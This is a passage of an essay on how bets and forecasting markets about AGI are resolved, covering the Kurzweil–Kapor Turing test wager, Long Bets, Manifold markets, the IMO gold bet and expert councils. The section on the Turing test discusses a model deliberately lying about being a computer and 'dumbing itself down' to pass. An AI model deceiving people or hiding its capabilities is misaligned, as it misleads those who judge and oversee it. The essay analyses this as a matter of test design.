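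- With probability 1/9, three candidates have a median of at least 3. Only the remaining one fails.
- With probability 1/9, only one candidate has a median of at least 3. One of the others then fails three-quarters of the time, and otherwise nobody does.

The average number of failures is 2 × 7/9 + 1 × 1/9 + 3/4 × 1/9 = 7/4. All four candidates have the same chance, so each fails with probability 7/16 and passes with probability 9/16, or about 56%.

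A perfect imitator's chance of passing both tests depends on how readily the judges call a candidate human. Suppose each judge draws a line somewhere in their ranking and calls everyone above it human and everyone below it a machine.

| Whom each judge calls a machine | Passes the verdict test | Passes both tests |
|---|---|---|
| Only the lowest-ranked candidate | 84% | 56% |
| The two lowest-ranked | 50% | 50% |
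| All but the highest-ranked | 16% | 16% |

Judges who know that there is exactly one machine should behave as in the top row, and they may well know this because the rules are public. But the committee writes the judges' instructions. If it let them suspect that there might be two or three machines, it could cut a perfect imitator's chance by more than two-thirds without changing the general rules.

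### Changing the rules

Kurzweil and Kapor may change the general rules only by agreement. If either is unavailable, the committee may change them instead. In both cases, a change is allowed only if the rules are inconsistent, unfair or infeasible, or if they conflict with Turing's intent of determining whether a machine has human-level intelligence.

The rules don't define "unfair", which is a broad word. While both men are available, the main protection is that each can veto a change. Without the other's consent, Kurzweil can't drop the ranking test for looking too hard to pass, and Kapor can't extend the interviews to ten hours. They could still fix a rule that works for neither of them. For example, they could revise the definition of a human if they agreed that a literal reading would make it infeasible to find any judges.

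If Kurzweil or Kapor dies or withdraws, the veto ends. Two committee members might then be able to make a change that he would have refused, although his replacement could argue against it.

### Who calls for a test, and who pays

Unlike Metaculus' question on weakly general AI, the wager gives particular people the power to have a machine tested. Kurzweil, his designee, any other committee member or the Long Now Foundation may call for a test (a "session" in the rules), and whoever does so selects or provides one computer. The rules also provide for a final session in 2029.

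A committee member who calls a session before the final one has to pay for it or raise the money. This discourages Kurzweil from entering every new chatbot in the hope of a lucky result. The foundation may also refuse to hold more than two of these early sessions if it finds the work excessive.

The limit is needed because Kurzweil wins the bet if a machine passes even one session. If a machine has a 50% chance of passing each session and the sessions are independent, he has an 87.5% chance of winning over three sessions.

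Under the rules, a member on Kapor's side could still call two early sessions with weak programs, after which the foundation could refuse to hold another before 2029. That would be expensive, and the committee might treat it as cheating. The rules also don't make clear who chooses the machine for the final session if Kurzweil and the foundation disagree. Each session includes only one computer, so that choice could decide the bet.

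### How many trials the machine must pass

The largest gap concerns the trials themselves. A session consists of "at least three" of them, which means at least 72 hours of interviews, but the rules never specify how many the machine must pass. The chances below assume three independent trials:

| Trials the machine must pass | 20% chance per trial | 50% chance per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 48.8% | 87.5% |
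| A majority | 10.4% | 50% |
| All three | 0.8% | 12.5% |

Kurzweil could argue from the text that success in any one of the three trials is enough. The text defines passing the Turing test as passing both the verdict test and the ranking test, and a machine can do both in a single trial. Kapor could answer that there would be little reason to require three trials if one success were enough. Under Kurzweil's reading, a poor imitator with a 20% chance of success in each trial would pass the session almost half the time.

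Requiring a pass in all three trials is too strict. If a fourth person took the machine's place and the judges believed that one candidate was a machine, that person would pass a single trial about 56% of the time and all three only about 18% of the time. A test of humanness that most humans would fail is hard to defend as fair. Requiring a majority is the obvious compromise, but neither the rules nor Turing's paper specifies it.

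It is also unclear who may set the number of trials. The committee can settle "any other details needed" to hold a session, so its third member could decide the number if it counts as such a detail. If it amounts to a change in the general rules, both bettors have to agree. Kurzweil and Kapor could avoid the dispute by agreeing on a number now, before a machine passes one trial out of two and each man knows which answer would favor him.

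The committee might also adopt a standard that isn't in the rules. On Manifold's *AGI When?*, a trader wondered whether the committee would want more evidence than the verdicts of two judges out of three. It could get more by holding extra trials, since three is only the minimum. Under a majority rule, extra trials would help a machine with more than a 50% chance of passing each trial and hurt one with less.

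### Why the losing side might accept the result

The main attraction of the committee is that a bettor is more likely to accept a loss if his own representative helped choose the judges. A fixed list can't offer this, and it leaves bettors with nobody to choose a replacement when the makers of a benchmark stop running it. Kurzweil and Kapor have a committee that can choose one, and both of them are represented on it.

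The rules also prevent the committee from deciding the verdict. Its members choose the judges and write the procedure, and the judges then decide without knowing which candidate is the machine. A member who badly wants Kurzweil to win can push for lenient judges but can't declare that the machine passed. A committee that met in 2030 to vote on whether AGI had arrived would give Ruth and Owen much less protection.

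The bet's written thresholds have already made it easy to dismiss one mistaken claim of success. In 2014, the University of Reading announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, and the Long Now Foundation publicly asked whether this settled the bet. Kapor answered "Not at all", according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and Kurzweil was not convinced either, though he stood to win the bet.

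The arrangement helps a forecaster less than it helps the bettors, because written rules narrow the committee's discretion without making its decisions predictable. She can work out what follows from two-hour interviews and a median rank, but she has to guess who will be on the committee, whom they will choose as judges and how many trials they will require. Those choices could move the same machine's result from 12.5% to 87.5%.

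### Machines that won't lie or can't seem ordinary

A machine as intelligent as any person could still lose Kurzweil the bet, because a model trained to be honest will say yes if a judge asks whether it is a computer. One trader on Manifold argued that nobody will train an AI to lie as thoroughly as the test demands, so Kurzweil should lose under the rules as written. Another sold shares because the result seemed to depend on someone building a badly misaligned model, one whose aims or behavior conflict with what people want from it.

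Both traders probably overstate the difficulty. The rules let every candidate invent a history, and the judges can know this in advance, so the machine would be closer to an actor than a fraudster. GPT-4.5 succeeded in five-minute chats after researchers instructed it to act human. Kurzweil also needs only one suitable machine. If the leading companies refuse to supply it, he could look for a developer willing to retrain a model whose weights anyone can download, though it might be weaker than the best ones.

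An AI can also give itself away by being too capable. Kurzweil said in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript* (2025) that an AI that can do four days of human work in 40 seconds "has to dumb itself down". Ben Bergen, a cognitive scientist who co-authored a study of language models in the Turing test, thinks the test increasingly measures humanlikeness, since raw brainpower is no longer the issue (UC San Diego, *AI can seem more human than real humans*).

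Kurzweil might therefore argue that failing a machine for being too intelligent would conflict with Turing's intent, and such a conflict is one of the four grounds for changing the rules. The argument is weak, because the slow, wrong answer to an addition problem in Turing's sample exchange suggests that Turing expected a machine to hide its strengths. Kurzweil himself wrote in 2002 that a machine would need more than human intelligence to imitate a human. The rules also can't be changed without Kapor's consent as long as he is available.

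The objection is more serious for what outsiders can learn from the result. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that by the end of 2029 some AI will be able to match people in conversation on any subject. If there is one, she sees a 70% chance that somebody will supply a version that can and will impersonate a person, and a 60% chance that this version will pass a session. Her forecast for Kurzweil is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 38%. If Kapor then wins, she should still be about 84% sure that the capable AI existed. She would learn much more from a win for Kurzweil, because a machine without that ability would be very unlikely to get through 24 hours of interviews.

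### Where the bet stands

By early December 2026, nobody had announced a committee or held a session, and neither man had conceded. Kapor's page on the Long Bets site listed no outcome in April 2026 and still showed the 2002 terms. Manifold's market on the wager was still open in June.

Results from other Turing tests won't settle the bet. Manifold's market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* resolves only when the Long Now Foundation announces a winner. Some traders think a concession is more likely than a test. Kapor might concede if he decides that AI could plainly pass, or Kurzweil might if he decides that no company will supply a machine that lies well enough.

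In 2025, Kurzweil told TWiT that he had always expected about five years in which some people would say machines were passing the test and others wouldn't believe it. He said that period had begun, and that by 2029 everyone would agree that machines had passed. General agreement might persuade Kapor to concede, but if it doesn't, the rules require a machine to pass a session for Kurzweil to win.

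Kurzweil has some reason to wait, since models keep improving and he doesn't have to raise money for the final session. But if he waits until 2029, he may get only one attempt. If a machine had a 50% chance of passing each session, three sessions would give him an 87.5% chance of winning, compared with 50% for one. The committee also has to be in place early enough to find judges and foils, agree on the number of trials and complete at least 72 hours of interviews before the end of 2029.

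## The case for trusting named people: bettors, Long Bets and market creators

Ruth and Owen's $1,000 wouldn't pay for a committee and 72 hours of interviews, so they could agree to talk in 2030 and decide who won, or let a friend they both trust decide. In *Long Term Bets*, the blogger jefftk (2019) reports settling most long-running bets in much this way. If the two sides trust each other and expect to stay in touch, they confirm the terms by email and work out the result when the date comes. With more money or less trust, they can put their stakes into a shared investment account.

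Two bettors usually know what they meant better than any written rule can express it. When the answer is obvious, they only have to say so. Long rules can make matters worse, because the loser can search them for a technicality that neither bettor had in mind. For example, Owen might know in 2030 that Ruth has won and still refuse to pay because nobody has tested the winning system on a 1984 video game, as the rules require.

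### How Long Bets settles a bet

People who want more protection can use Long Bets, which Stewart Brand and Kevin Kelly launched to make forecasters bet money on their predictions, according to Wired's *Long Bets* (2002). The Long Now Foundation's *The Rules of Long Bets* requires both sides to use their real names, publish their arguments and pay at least $200 each in advance. The bet must run for at least two years, and the foundation must approve it.

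The odds are always even, and one side wins everything. The foundation believes that ruling out partial wins pushes people to write clear terms. When the bet ends, the bettors settle it themselves if both are alive and agree on who won. Otherwise the foundation decides. Either way, it announces the outcome for public discussion.

The foundation has to judge a bet only if a bettor dies or is dishonest. Its published rules don't cover how it would weigh conflicting evidence or whether a loser could appeal. Kurzweil and Kapor added their own detailed protocol, but Ruth and Owen would rely on the foundation to decide what "AGI" meant in 2026.

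An arbiter that may have to outlive the bettors costs money. *The Million Dollar Long Bet* explains that the stakes go to charity to avoid laws against wagering, and that the foundation keeps half of the investment growth, partly to pay for future adjudication. jefftk estimates that on a 30-year bet, with growth of 4% a year above inflation, the foundation gets 41% of the pot.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, found no complaints about misjudged bets as of 2017, but only about nine bets had finished by then. In the most famous one, the investor Warren Buffett bet that the S&P 500 stock index would beat a selection of hedge funds over ten years. His opponent, Ted Seides, conceded in May 2017, months before the end, so no judge was needed. Stock returns are also easy to look up, so the case provides little evidence of how the foundation would handle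 a dispute over AGI.

A public bet can keep people honest. In a discussion of *Long Bets by Confidence Level*, a programmer who wrote the original software for Long Bets argued that people use the site to make a point in public, and that nobody uses it to raise the most money for charity. By this argument, a bettor who refuses to admit an obvious loss damages the reputation that the bet was supposed to improve.

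### The Olympiad market

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives students six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day. In February 2022, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI researchers who disagreed about how abruptly AI would advance, published forecasts of whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard by 2025. Christiano gave it an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%.

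Christiano and Yudkowsky bet credit instead of money. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) promised Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit if an AI won gold. Yudkowsky had given that outcome a probability of 16% and Christiano had given it 8%, so Yudkowsky would earn log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit. If no AI won gold, Christiano would earn log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. Long Bets couldn't have hosted this disagreement, because at even odds both men would have wanted to bet on NO.

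Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* let other people trade on the outcome, and would resolve YES if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. The market's creator, Austin, said he would give them time to confer, but that one man's acknowledgment would be enough even if the other disagreed.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had forecast slightly different things. Christiano meant an AI built before the contest. Yudkowsky had written of the "technical capability existing by end of 2025", which might include a system finished in the autumn, when the problems and solutions were widely available online. One trader on Manifold refused to bet because so much depended on whether "two random people" thought a test was fair. The trader also complained that the market was tilted towards YES because a yes from either man was enough. That is correct as arithmetic. If each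 man had a 10% chance of wrongly accepting a result, and their errors were independent, the chance of a false YES would be 19%, compared with 1% if both had to agree.

Christiano dealt with much of this by explaining on Manifold, before the 2025 contest, how he would judge. Only complete solutions would count. The system had to finish each day's problems in four and a half hours, and if its makers wouldn't give a time for a design that seemed to need enormous computing power, he would assume it had taken longer. A company couldn't enter a hundred systems and report the one that won, but it could mark its own system's work if the result looked "defensible" to him. If serious doubt remained, he would resolve the market to his own probability that the answers deserved gold. Long Bets forbids this kind of partial result.

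He also said that if Yudkowsky claimed victory based on a test in late 2025, he wouldn't love it but wouldn't think it was crazy, and that it would mean the two of them "just weren't predicting the same event".

Having an arbiter who could answer questions also helped in smaller disputes. Two traders on Manifold argued at length about whether a new model could make the market resolve YES by solving the 2024 problems. One of them had 10,000 units of the site's play money on NO. Christiano ended the argument by joining the discussion and saying that he would now judge only by the 2025 contest.

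### Who graded the gold medals

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a score of 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both systems solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth. According to the announcement reproduced in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, three former Olympiad medalists, hired or invited by OpenAI, graded each proof independently and then agreed on the scores. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the Olympiad's own coordinators graded Google's proofs, using the same criteria as for the students.

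Both companies scored 35, the minimum for gold, so either would have missed the medal with one point less. One reader of OpenAI's announcement suspected that fairer judges might have marked OpenAI's work just below the line. The difference in grading didn't matter for the market, because Google's officially graded result was enough by itself and Christiano had already said he would accept a company's own marking. OpenAI also published its proofs, so any mathematician could look for mistakes.

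Luong and Lockhart note that in the official grading, the coordinators checked the answers but not the system or process that produced them. Everyone had to take both companies' word on the time limit and the number of attempts. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), pointed out that a team of students could go from no medal to gold if their leader gave them more time, offered hints or submitted only their best attempts. He declined to comment on self-reported results from companies that hadn't disclosed their methods in advance.

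Christiano had some grounds to dispute the result, because he had mainly doubted that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and neither system had solved the sixth problem. He conceded anyway, and the market resolved YES, according to a comment under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Traders had put the chance at only 45% in a July snapshot, so the outcome was a surprise. The concession was convincing partly because it came from the man whose forecast had done worse. The market's rules also allowed Yudkowsky to settle it by declaring himself the winner, which would have been much less convincing.

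A real-money market on the same milestone headed for the opposite result. *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, with 929 traders and about $1 million in volume, was to resolve YES if "any AI" got gold by the end of the year. But one of two outside competitions, the IMO Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize, had to show that an AI had won. The Grand Challenge required developers to release their system openly before the contest, which Yudkowsky had called a "foolish little real-world obstacle" in 2021. Neither company had done so. The last listed trades priced NO at 99.9 cents, so people who had correctly predicted a gold medal were about to lose their money.

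This is good evidence that named people can look past a technicality, but weaker evidence that they don't need rules, because Christiano had written a fairly long set by the time of the contest.

### The image bet

The blogger Scott Alexander showed how an honest bettor can misjudge his own bet. In June 2022, he bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that by June 2025 an image generator would be able to draw scenes with several objects in the right relation to each other. They agreed on five prompts, such as a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. The generator would get ten tries at each prompt, and Alexander would win if at least one picture was right in every detail for three of the five. If they disagreed, Gwern would judge.

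In September, after three months, Alexander announced that he had won. A reader with access to Google's Imagen had run the prompts for him. Imagen wouldn't draw people, so they had used robots instead. Alexander thought three of the scenes were correct, but many of his readers disagreed. Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge AI, then asked his professional raters to assess the pictures, and they concluded that Imagen had failed. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

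Alexander claimed victory again in the summer of 2025, this time with pictures from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Gwern agreed that he had won. Some readers still argued about whether the raven in his celebratory picture was sitting on a real shoulder, and whether a basketball was red or orange.

The terms of this bet were short and specific, and Alexander had no obvious wish to cheat. He still accepted pictures that neutral raters rejected, probably because he wanted to be right and had stopped looking for flaws. The mistake could be corrected because he had made his claim in public, where people could object, and because the deadline was almost three years away. If he had made the same mistake on the last day, Gwern would have had to settle a dispute.

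### Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage are betting on whether AI can do at least eight of their ten tasks, described earlier as a proposed test of AGI, by the end of 2027. Under the terms they give in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if it can. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, the bet favors Brundage only if the chance of success is above 10/11, or about 91%.

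An ordinary adult can do some of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film or learning a new video game in a few hours. Others need an expert, such as writing a legal brief without inventing any cases or producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The hardest include writing "Pulitzer-caliber" books and "Oscar-caliber" screenplays and making "Nobel-caliber" scientific discoveries, all with little or no human involvement.

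A panel that both men accept will decide what counts. It has "broad discretion", may consult anyone and can take months. The judges therefore don't have to wait for somebody to build and test the right product, which has been a problem with the Metaculus lists. They can ask whether a task was feasible at a modest cost, and the two men suggest $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. They can also decide how general the winning systems are. The ten tasks can't be split among ten completely separate systems, but some tailoring is fine.

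Readers of the bet wanted more detail. One complained that it didn't require repeated success, so a single lucky legal brief might count. Another pointed out that 10,000 lines of code can mean very different things, depending on the language and the program. When somebody asked about films with ambiguous endings, one of the bettors replied that a great answer might be "hard to say", with considerations on each side (Marcus and Brundage). He added that he wouldn't be a judge himself.

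The two men did clarify one task, and made it easier, after a mathematician raised concerns. They had first asked for an AI that could translate arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. The judges will now test the AI on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and it has to get all 20 right. But the proofs may use only theorems and definitions that are already in libraries of computer-checked mathematics, or that a reader can trace back to those libraries through a limited number of extra pages. The two men still left the page limit to be announced and gave the judges the final say.

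They can't pin down the prizes in this way. If AI can clearly do the other seven tasks, it still needs one more, so Brundage wins only if the judges accept at least one book, screenplay or discovery as prize-worthy. Suppose the three decisions are independent. If a generous panel has a 50% chance of accepting each one, his chance of winning is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If a strict panel has a 10% chance of accepting each, it is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A major mathematical proof by an AI would raise further questions, such as whether mathematics counts as a science and how much the researchers helped.

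The published terms don't name any judges, so forecasters have to guess who they will be. In early 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance, but AI has improved a great deal since then. The bettors have at least reduced their own reasons to fight over the result. Each has promised to donate his full stake to a charity of his choice even if he wins, so the result mostly determines who can say he was right.

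### When the market's creator decides

On Manifold, the person who creates a question often judges it too. This takes little enough effort to allow thousands of markets, but the quality of the judging varies. The creator of *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* was new to the site and had to ask traders how to resolve it. The creator of *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* planned to settle it by "general consensus" and, because that was vague, promised not to bet. The promise removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it doesn't help traders predict what the creator will regard as a consensus.

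Manifold's flagship AI market, *AGI When?*, has the same weakness. It resolves to the year in which an AI exists that can pass a "high quality, adversarial Turing test", and Manifold uses it for the big clock on its AI page. For testing criteria, Manifold refers traders to a Metaculus question and the Kurzweil–Kapor wager, but doesn't choose between them or say what happens if a system would pass one test and fail the other. It also says that the criteria are "still in draft form" and may change to match the spirit of the question better, which leaves the verdict to the company.

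One trader asked when the tests would take place, whether any committee ran them every year, and how anyone could know that current AI wouldn't already pass. Another replied that no tests seemed to be planned. The lack of tests could affect who wins, because the market asks when a capable system "exists". Manifold could decide in 2029 that the right answer was 2026, and traders who had correctly guessed the date of the first public test would lose.

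Traders also had to work out what "high quality" meant. One took it to mean AI experts as judges, people with science doctorates as human foils and hours for each interview, a much stricter standard than anything in the market's description. The last answer, 2049, also caused confusion. A trader who had put everything on "after 2025" worried about losing it all if AGI came in 2051. Others explained that 2049 would cover all later years too, but one of them added that the choice was up to Manifold.

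Manifold knows that loose criteria suit some markets better than others. It briefly offered a sweepstakes version of the Olympiad market, with prizes worth real money, and then closed it. It told a trader that the criteria were "not really good enough" for a sweepstakes market.

### Death, quarrels and second thoughts

If Ruth dies in 2028, a bet she agreed by email will probably end. Long Bets is much safer, since the foundation can rule without her and can choose a similar charity if hers has closed. The Olympiad market could also have been resolved if either man had died, because the other's word was enough. But none of these arrangements can replace what the dead person knew. If only Ruth could explain what she meant by "AGI", the foundation would have to work out her meaning from her published argument.

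Disputes are less of a risk when the terms are numerical. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* (Remmelt and Abramovitch, 2025), Remmelt bet $5,000 against Abramovitch's $25,000 that the market would crash by the end of 2026. They defined a crash as at least two of the following: low annual revenue at OpenAI, low annual revenue at Anthropic, or a low quarter for Nvidia's data center business. Well before the deadline, Abramovitch decided he had won and asked for his $5,000, as he wrote in the discussion under the bet. Anthropic's revenue for the first weeks of 2026 was already well above the $400 million limit for the whole year, and OpenAI was also far above its limit. Only the Nvidia condition could still be met, which wasn't enough for a crash, so Remmelt would have found it hard to disagree in good faith.

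Marcus and Brundage have no such numbers for a great screenplay, and they could quarrel over who should judge it, because each can reject any judge the other suggests. Kurzweil and Kapor let the Long Now Foundation fill an empty seat, but the Marcus–Brundage terms don't say who chooses the panel if the two men can't agree. They would have to find a mediator when one of them had the most to gain from delay.

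An honest bettor can also come to remember the bet differently. By the time an AI won Olympiad gold, more than three years after the forecasts, one reader of *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* admitted to having lost track of what the original disagreement was about. The problem is worse with "AGI", because the word's common meaning keeps changing. In 2030, Owen may sincerely believe that he always meant a machine that could replace a colleague, and Ruth may just as sincerely remember him agreeing with her.

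They could guard against this by doing now what Christiano did before the 2025 contest. Each could write a page on how they would judge awkward cases, such as a system that writes excellent software but needs a person to check it on long projects. If their answers differed, Ruth and Owen would find out in 2026, when either could still change the terms or call off the bet.

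## The case for a panel of experts: councils that rule and panels that vote

Ruth and Owen could each write that page and still find in 2030 that neither page covers the system in question. They may also know too little about AI to judge it. Several experts could judge it for them. Experts can read a technical report and notice when a company has staged a demonstration, and if one of them has an unusual idea of AGI, the others can outvote that person.

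Voting helps most when the dispute is about a fact, such as whether an AI learned a job without help. If five experts each have a 70% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. The improvement is smaller if all five rely on the same company's account. It disappears if they agree about the facts but disagree about what "AGI" means, because the vote then shows only which meaning is more popular on the panel, though that may still be enough to settle a bet.

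Some panels are small councils that study a question and issue a ruling, like the expert panel that OpenAI and Microsoft wrote into their contract in 2025 to check any declaration of AGI. Others are large groups whose members answer a survey separately, and the result is a count of their opinions.

### Four kinds of question for a council

Jacob Lagerros and Ben Goldhaber of Parallel Forecast, a small forecasting organization, set up the AI Forecasting Resolution Council in 2019. Its volunteer AI researchers would settle questions for any forecasting project that asked. The founders hoped the council would let people forecast four kinds of question that are hard to settle with fixed criteria.

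Counterfactual questions are about what people could have built if they had tried. Suppose that in 2000 a forecaster predicted that by 2020 a program would play Othello better than any human after learning only from games against itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess and Go this way, so its design would very probably have worked for Othello too. But if nobody built the Othello version, the prediction failed on a strict reading. A council would let the forecaster answer a better question, which is whether experts would be more than 95% confident that the experiment would work if someone had run it with 2020 technology and a set budget.

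A council could also help with Metaculus' question on weakly general AI. In the earlier example, a forecaster was 95% sure of a capable system but had to forecast only 29%, because the tests might never take place. Suppose a council could rule on whether the system would pass. She expects the council to answer YES with probability 0.9 if the system is capable and 0.1 if it isn't. Her forecast is then 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86, which is much closer to her 95% confidence in a capable system.

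Similarity questions arise when researchers replace one benchmark with another. For example, OpenAI built OpenAI Five to play the team video game Dota 2. If researchers moved on to a new version of the game, a council could decide whether a later program was better than OpenAI Five. Forecasters could then focus on progress in AI without having to predict which game researchers would use.

A council could also decide what counts as "hard-coded domain knowledge", meaning facts about a task that programmers build into a system so that it doesn't have to learn them. Programmers can also give a learning system extra points for useful intermediate steps, and a council could decide how many of these hints a system can get and still count as learning from "first principles". A council would also need to define "unified" in the Metaculus questions.

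In a valuation question, forecasters directly predict an evaluator's opinion. The founders' example was iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal for training powerful AI safely in many small steps that people can oversee. A question writer could list experiments whose results would support the proposal, or could ask how plausible a chosen evaluator will find it in three years. The founders saw that forecasters might then study the evaluator and neglect the research, so they wanted evaluators whose verdicts would be easiest to predict by thinking about the research.

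"AGI by 2030" combines several of these. Whether a system could learn a new job if someone trained it like a new employee is a counterfactual question, and whether AGI requires that ability is a question of definition.

### How the council was meant to work

Parallel Forecast called for at least five members at first and perhaps 20 or more later. They would come from different organizations and branches of AI, and each would be at least a PhD student. They also had to understand that a question's literal wording can differ from its intent.

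The council would meet for each batch of questions, roughly every quarter. Members would sign a public pledge to answer by a date set in advance, which would give forecasters some protection against a council that never ruled. A majority vote would decide yes-or-no questions. The organizers would add each verdict to a public dictionary so that later question writers could see how the council had interpreted a term.

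But members didn't have to give reasons, so a forecaster might learn from the dictionary that the council had accepted one AI agent as a single system without knowing whether it would accept the next one. The organizers would also have had some influence over the results, because they chose which requests went to the council and prepared the background reading.

Parallel Forecast saw no need to limit the number of judges, since it could choose at random who would vote on each verdict. A company wouldn't know whom to lobby, and forecasters would have to consider the views of the whole council instead of one member's quirks. But the draw would add some luck. Suppose 12 of 20 members would vote YES and the organizers draw five of the 20. YES would win in only about 70% of draws, though it would always win a vote of the full council. If 16 of the 20 would vote YES, it would win in about 97% of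 draws. Random selection therefore matters most when the council is closely divided, and a forecaster who knew every member's opinion could still lose.

It is unclear whether the council ever issued a verdict. The organizers called the first round experimental and expected it to last about a year. By 2023, other forecasters who wanted such a council wrote as though none was available, which suggests that this one had not become a permanent service.

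### Estimates instead of rulings

Those forecasters were Sempere's group, which drew up a long list of AI questions for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Many of the questions resolve to the "best estimate" of a "resolution council". The group described the council in a separate specification and didn't tie the questions to any existing body, so a forecasting site could use its own council.

On this list, the council has to do research as well as interpret words. One question is how much the Chinese government will spend on training AI models between 2024 and 2040. The authors expected that China probably wouldn't disclose the figure and that its mix of state and private business would make the total hard to define, so the council would have to make a good-faith estimate. Other questions cover the computing power used for the largest training run and the year in which AI will generate most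 of the design work for at least 15% of American patents.

A council can also notice when a system passes a test in a way that defeats the test's purpose. One question on the list is how much computing power a program needs to play the board game Go at the level of a top professional. An online Go site could supply the rating, but the site might close. Another test would be beating an existing top program half the time, but a new program could do that by exploiting its opponent's bugs. The list suggests that someone might simply have to recognize the level on sight.

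They also saw a limit to what a council can add. One question is how much risk of human extinction or a permanent AI takeover would come from the first training run ten times larger than GPT-4's. A council could give a number, but they thought this would partly defeat the point, because its members might still be guessing and know no more than the forecasters. Experts are much more useful when they will have evidence at the deadline that forecasters don't have today. For example, a council judging AGI in 2030 could use the AI systems of that year.

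### Fifteen minutes at Metaculus

A council also takes a lot of its members' time. Parallel Forecast estimated that each member would spend three hours on each batch of questions, plus two to six hours on overhead. A council of five would therefore spend 25 to 45 hours per batch, or 2.5 to 4.5 hours per question if a batch had ten. Metaculus generally rejects questions that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, except for important ones.

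Only the site's administrators can resolve its public questions, and under its current guidelines, question writers should not give that power to themselves or other community members. The author's hand-picked committee in the 2020 question on general AI doesn't fit those guidelines well.

According to Metaculus, the administrators may also decline to answer a question. They resolve it as Ambiguous when it isn't clear what happened and annul it when events overturn one of its assumptions, and nobody gets a score in either case. Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract and prefers to follow the written text, because otherwise two careful readers who understood a vague question differently would get different scores through no fault of their own. A council with wide discretion would leave fewer questions unanswered, but it would sometimes penalize a forecaster for a reasonable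 reading that the council didn't share.

### Experts as a backup

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, uses small groups of experts more sparingly in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel answers regular surveys about the future of AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) covers the first three surveys and describes 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy. The institute also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests.

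Most LEAP questions have a fixed criterion and a backup. For example, panelists forecast the best AI score on the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark. The research group Epoch AI normally supplies the score. If it hasn't published one in the year before the deadline, perhaps because the benchmark has become too easy, the institute will decide with help from at least three experts in evaluating models. The institute may also adjust or reject a score if the model was trained on the problems.

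This deals with a weakness of the Metaculus lists, which have no regular way to continue when companies stop reporting a benchmark. The experts have a narrow job, so forecasters can mostly think about mathematics. The experts also can't be LEAP panelists, so none will have a forecast on the question to defend.

### Three futures and a vote

The institute let the panel itself decide the outcome of its broadest question about AI progress. In the summer of 2025, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. They predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each description, at that date, as the best match for what had happened.

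The descriptions, which fill about two pages, concern what AI can do and not how widely people use it. An AI has to do a task about as reliably as a 2025 professional, and the computing can't cost more than that person's pay. Some of the details are:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Freelance programming** | About half of eight-hour jobs | Almost all jobs of up to five days | No human can outperform AI |
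| **Writing** | Respectable short stories | Novels that publishers would accept after normal editing | Pulitzer-caliber novels |
| **Research** | Good literature reviews, but few new solutions | Rapid improvements to existing technology | Years of work in days, weeks or months |
| **Household robots** | Make coffee in some homes, with occasional help | Make coffee in any American home | Also fix the plumbing |

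A system doesn't have to match every detail, so panelists can weigh strengths against weaknesses, which a list of required conditions doesn't allow. If AI can write superb software in 2030 but can't fix a sink, each panelist will decide how much that failure matters.

In December 2030, the institute will ask the panel which scenario best matches progress so far. If LEAP no longer exists or its membership has changed a lot, the institute will recruit a similar panel, with 40% of its members from computer science, 35% from policy, 15% from industry and 10% from economics. The institute may well need to do this, because it has planned its regular surveys only through 2028.

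Unlike the backup experts for FrontierMath, many of the voters in 2030 may have made forecasts about the vote. Someone who predicted in 2025 that progress would be slow might want to see slow progress. But one vote among 339 changes a share by only 0.3 percentage points, and the institute also plans to reward truthful answers.

On average, the experts predicted that 23% of panelists would choose rapid progress and 28% slow progress, which leaves about 49% for moderate progress.

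### A vote share reported as a probability

When the institute published these results in November 2025, it described the 23% as the chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. Four days later, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, by a forum user called Yarrow (2025), criticized the choice of scenarios. Yarrow noticed soon afterwards that the panelists had predicted shares of a vote, not probabilities.

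Yarrow compared this with asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull has erupted again. Almost all will say yes or almost none will. Someone who thinks an eruption is slightly more likely than not might therefore answer 100%, and someone who thinks it slightly less likely than not might answer 0%.

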